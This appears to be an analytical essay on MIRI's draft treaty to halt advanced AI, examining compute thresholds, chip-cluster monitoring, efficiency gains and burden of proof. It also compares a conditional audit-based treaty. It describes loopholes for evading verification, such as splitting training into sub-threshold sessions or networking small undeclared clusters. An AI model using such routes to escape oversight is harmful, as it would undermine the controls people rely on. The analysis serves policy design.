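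The third measure is testing. Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits should change. The results would show what a given amount of compute can now produce, but would not themselves make a model illegal. The approved list makes these tests less informative, because declared models would use only permitted methods and so would not show how much a secret laboratory could achieve with a new method. The body could still detect gains from better use of permitted methods and from new ways of prompting old models.

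The head of the technical body could change the compute limits, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is far faster than adding the Novichoks to the chemical schedules, which took 600 days. But the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could restore the old limit after a month. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects against pressure to relax the rules. It would also make it just as hard to lower the limits permanently, and an AI treaty will probably need to lower limits more often than raise them.

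A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt. It has the same compute limits, presumption and thirty-day rule, but a council of fifteen states could make an emergency change permanent by majority vote. No single state could block a cut to the limits, although the United States and China might be less willing to join a treaty in which other states could outvote them. This draft also omits the list of techniques, and it would treat a monitored run as approved if the agency did not reply within thirty days.

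### Sixteen chips

Compute limits are useful only if inspectors can find the computers. The 2025 draft would require owners to put any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost around $500,000 in total in 2025, in declared and monitored sites. The draft compares chips by total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules. One H100 has a rating of 15,840.

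An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, or about twice as many 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 2 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that speed they reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. The arithmetic is right, but both times would double with 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation.

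The paper's appendix also estimates how soon after the treaty took effect authorities would find clusters of each size. The middle column below, for the post-training limit, comes from the same formula.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ | Authorities find them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
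| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

Under the plan, the authorities would find most clusters at about the time the clusters could finish a banned run on a new model. They would have much less time with old models. Someone with a downloaded model and sixteen undeclared chips could pass the post-training limit in ten and a half weeks, while the authorities might take two years to find a cluster only slightly larger. The treaty text gives states only 120 days to locate and declare every cluster above the limit, so the appendix assumes they would miss the deadline for the smallest ones.

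The definitions do not specify whether the compute from successive runs on the same model is added together, as it is under the European rules when the original developer continues the training. A group with sixteen chips could run fifty weekly sessions in a year, each just under 10²² FLOP, and put nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP into an old model without reporting anything, arguing that each session was a separate run. One sentence in Article II would close this gap.

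The draft addresses clustering, which undermined the computer export limits of the 1990s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work on the same task over a network. Ten groups with sixteen chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if their chips worked as efficiently together as separately. Under the third condition, their network would be illegal unless they declared it, but an inspector would have to notice that the computers were working on the same task.

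### If efficiency keeps rising

Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. They accept that the size of cluster inspectors must watch would fall at the same rate. A limit of sixteen chips would drop to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. From then on, inspectors would need to track single chips.

Sixteen chips now need two years to train a model at the Strict Threshold. At the same rate of improvement, they would need eight months to train an equivalent model a year from now, and 27 days three years from now. If the limits stayed the same, the owners would have to report the 27-day run, which would use about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, but no inspector would know about the chips. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. In three and a half to four and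 a half years, one home computer could therefore match what sixteen H100s do now over a two-year run.

The research ban therefore has to work very well. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, the cluster limit falls from sixteen chips to one after ln 16 / ln g years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the limit is one chip |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 10% | 29 |

A ban that cut the yearly gain from threefold to 50% would be a remarkable achievement, but it would extend the halt by only about four years. To sustain the halt for three decades without monitoring individual chips, the parties would have to hold gains to around 10% a year.

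The parties could respond by making chips that inspectors can monitor from a distance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and manufacturers would then have to produce them or refit old chips. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try. The parties could instead destroy existing chips and stop making new ones, so that a cheating state would need more time. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because they want people to keep the benefits of existing models. Their design depends on stopping most algorithmic progress.

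### A number its authors call a guess

MIRI calls the thresholds its "current best guess". It describes adopting them as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins. The 10²² threshold is a second gamble, because unmonitored groups might use better methods that they had developed illegally. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds in other proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, though some trigger audits and others bans.

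MIRI replies that ignorance calls for a low limit, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. This supports a limit well below the danger, but it does not show that 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough. A better argument is that developers had already trained models with somewhat more compute, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI did not consider these dangerous in the relevant sense. That evidence applies to the methods of 2025. The May 2026 summary keeps the same limits, although a 10²⁴ model could be considerably more capable by then.

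The United States and the Soviet Union set a limited precedent in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over vague wording, and a cap can do this even if its level is arbitrary. But the power of a 150-kiloton explosion is fixed, while the AI models allowed under a fixed compute cap can become more capable as training methods improve.

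The permission to keep using old models is harder to defend now than it was in 2025. It rested on the assumption that existing models were not yet dangerous enough to need controls on their use. The draft accepted that a model capable of causing a catastrophe when someone runs it would need such controls. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold differs from the draft's standard, but a treaty drafted today would have to consider whether to restrict the use of models like Astra as well as further training.

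### Researchers and small projects

Inspectors can count chips, but research may consist of a few people thinking and running small experiments. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to building the most advanced models. Governments could keep track of that many people, but they also put attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000 and the number of people with basic technical knowledge in the millions or tens of millions.

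They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret efforts but admit that smaller ones would be harder to find. Their argument about incentives is more persuasive. Most researchers want legal, paid work, so a ban on funding and publication would discourage many of them even without inspections. It would also end the open exchange through which methods now spread. The ban would probably slow progress considerably, but based on the calculation above, progress might have to nearly stop.

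There are legal difficulties too. The main precedent cited is an American law of 1946 that made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thought of it, even in private work. The courts have not settled whether the US Constitution allows this. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

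A new method of building AI that needed few chips would defeat most of the system, and Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would not be robust if other approaches to AI succeeded. Article I would still ban a project that used such a method to pursue superintelligence, just as the general purpose criterion covered the Novichoks before anyone listed them. But a small project would break no compute limit, so the presumption would not apply, and its accusers would need other evidence that it aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose extending the research restrictions to other approaches if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence, and acting soon, while advanced AI still needs thousands of specialised chips.

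### Who has to prove what

The presumption moves the burden of proof from the accuser to the developer. Scholefield and colleagues describe a wider disagreement about this. Researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove a model dangerous. He wants tests that would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries. They accept that developers cannot yet provide the ideal evidence, an explanation of how their systems reach conclusions.

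A compute limit with a presumption removes the need to wait for either kind of proof. It is also fair in one respect, because developers know the rule beforehand and can apply for an exception. But it would hurt a developer who broke the limit for a harmless purpose. If a company trained a self-driving system with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and never asked for an exception, the treaty would treat the company as trying to build something that could destroy humanity.

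The AI Act also uses a presumption, but a European developer can challenge it, and its immediate result is a set of safety duties. Under the dispute procedure in MIRI's draft, an accused state must reply within five days and the Executive Council may investigate, but the draft gives no standard for overturning the presumption. The council would also review any use of force. Because its decisions need consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft could keep the presumption as grounds for stopping a training run and sending inspectors, but require separate evidence of danger before any state used force.

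### A treaty that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would ban no model in advance. Training compute would determine which models need an audit. AI safety institutes, which several governments run to test models, would audit them during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause development. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used.

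| | 2023 compute cap | MIRI's 2025 draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, human-level AI and superintelligence | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³, superintelligence | None in advance, but a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Lower trigger | Safeguards above 10²¹ FLOP | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP | Audits above a limit that the institutes would set |
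| Response to better algorithms | Yearly review | Research restrictions, approved techniques, tests and emergency changes | Institutes revise the limit |
| Main judge | The parties, and later an agency | The United States and China | National AI safety institutes |

This arrangement has an advantage over MIRI's because a mistaken compute limit would lead to an unnecessary audit instead of a ban, so the parties could set the limit low without stopping useful work. The treaty would also need no restrictions on research, which should make it easier for states to accept. As algorithms improved, however, the institutes would have to keep lowering the limit and auditing more models, and eventually they would face the same problem of finding very small training runs.

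The treaty would also depend on tests that are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. MIRI would object that the world should stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Periodic audits have the same weakness as companies' checkpoint tests, since a model could become dangerous between them.

The wording also does not settle the hardest case, in which an institute is unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. The institute "should be convinced" that the model does not, but development must pause only if the institute determines that it does. OpenAI faced this kind of uncertainty in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The treaty would need to state whether training continues in such a case, which would put the burden of proof on the accuser,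 or stops, which would put it on the developer.

States would also have to trust one another's institutes. Security rules may limit an institute to examining the inner workings of models from its own country, so other parties would have to accept its results without repeating the tests. When the proposal appeared, China had no single official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that shared the role. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both be present at each monitored run, and either side could refuse to approve it.
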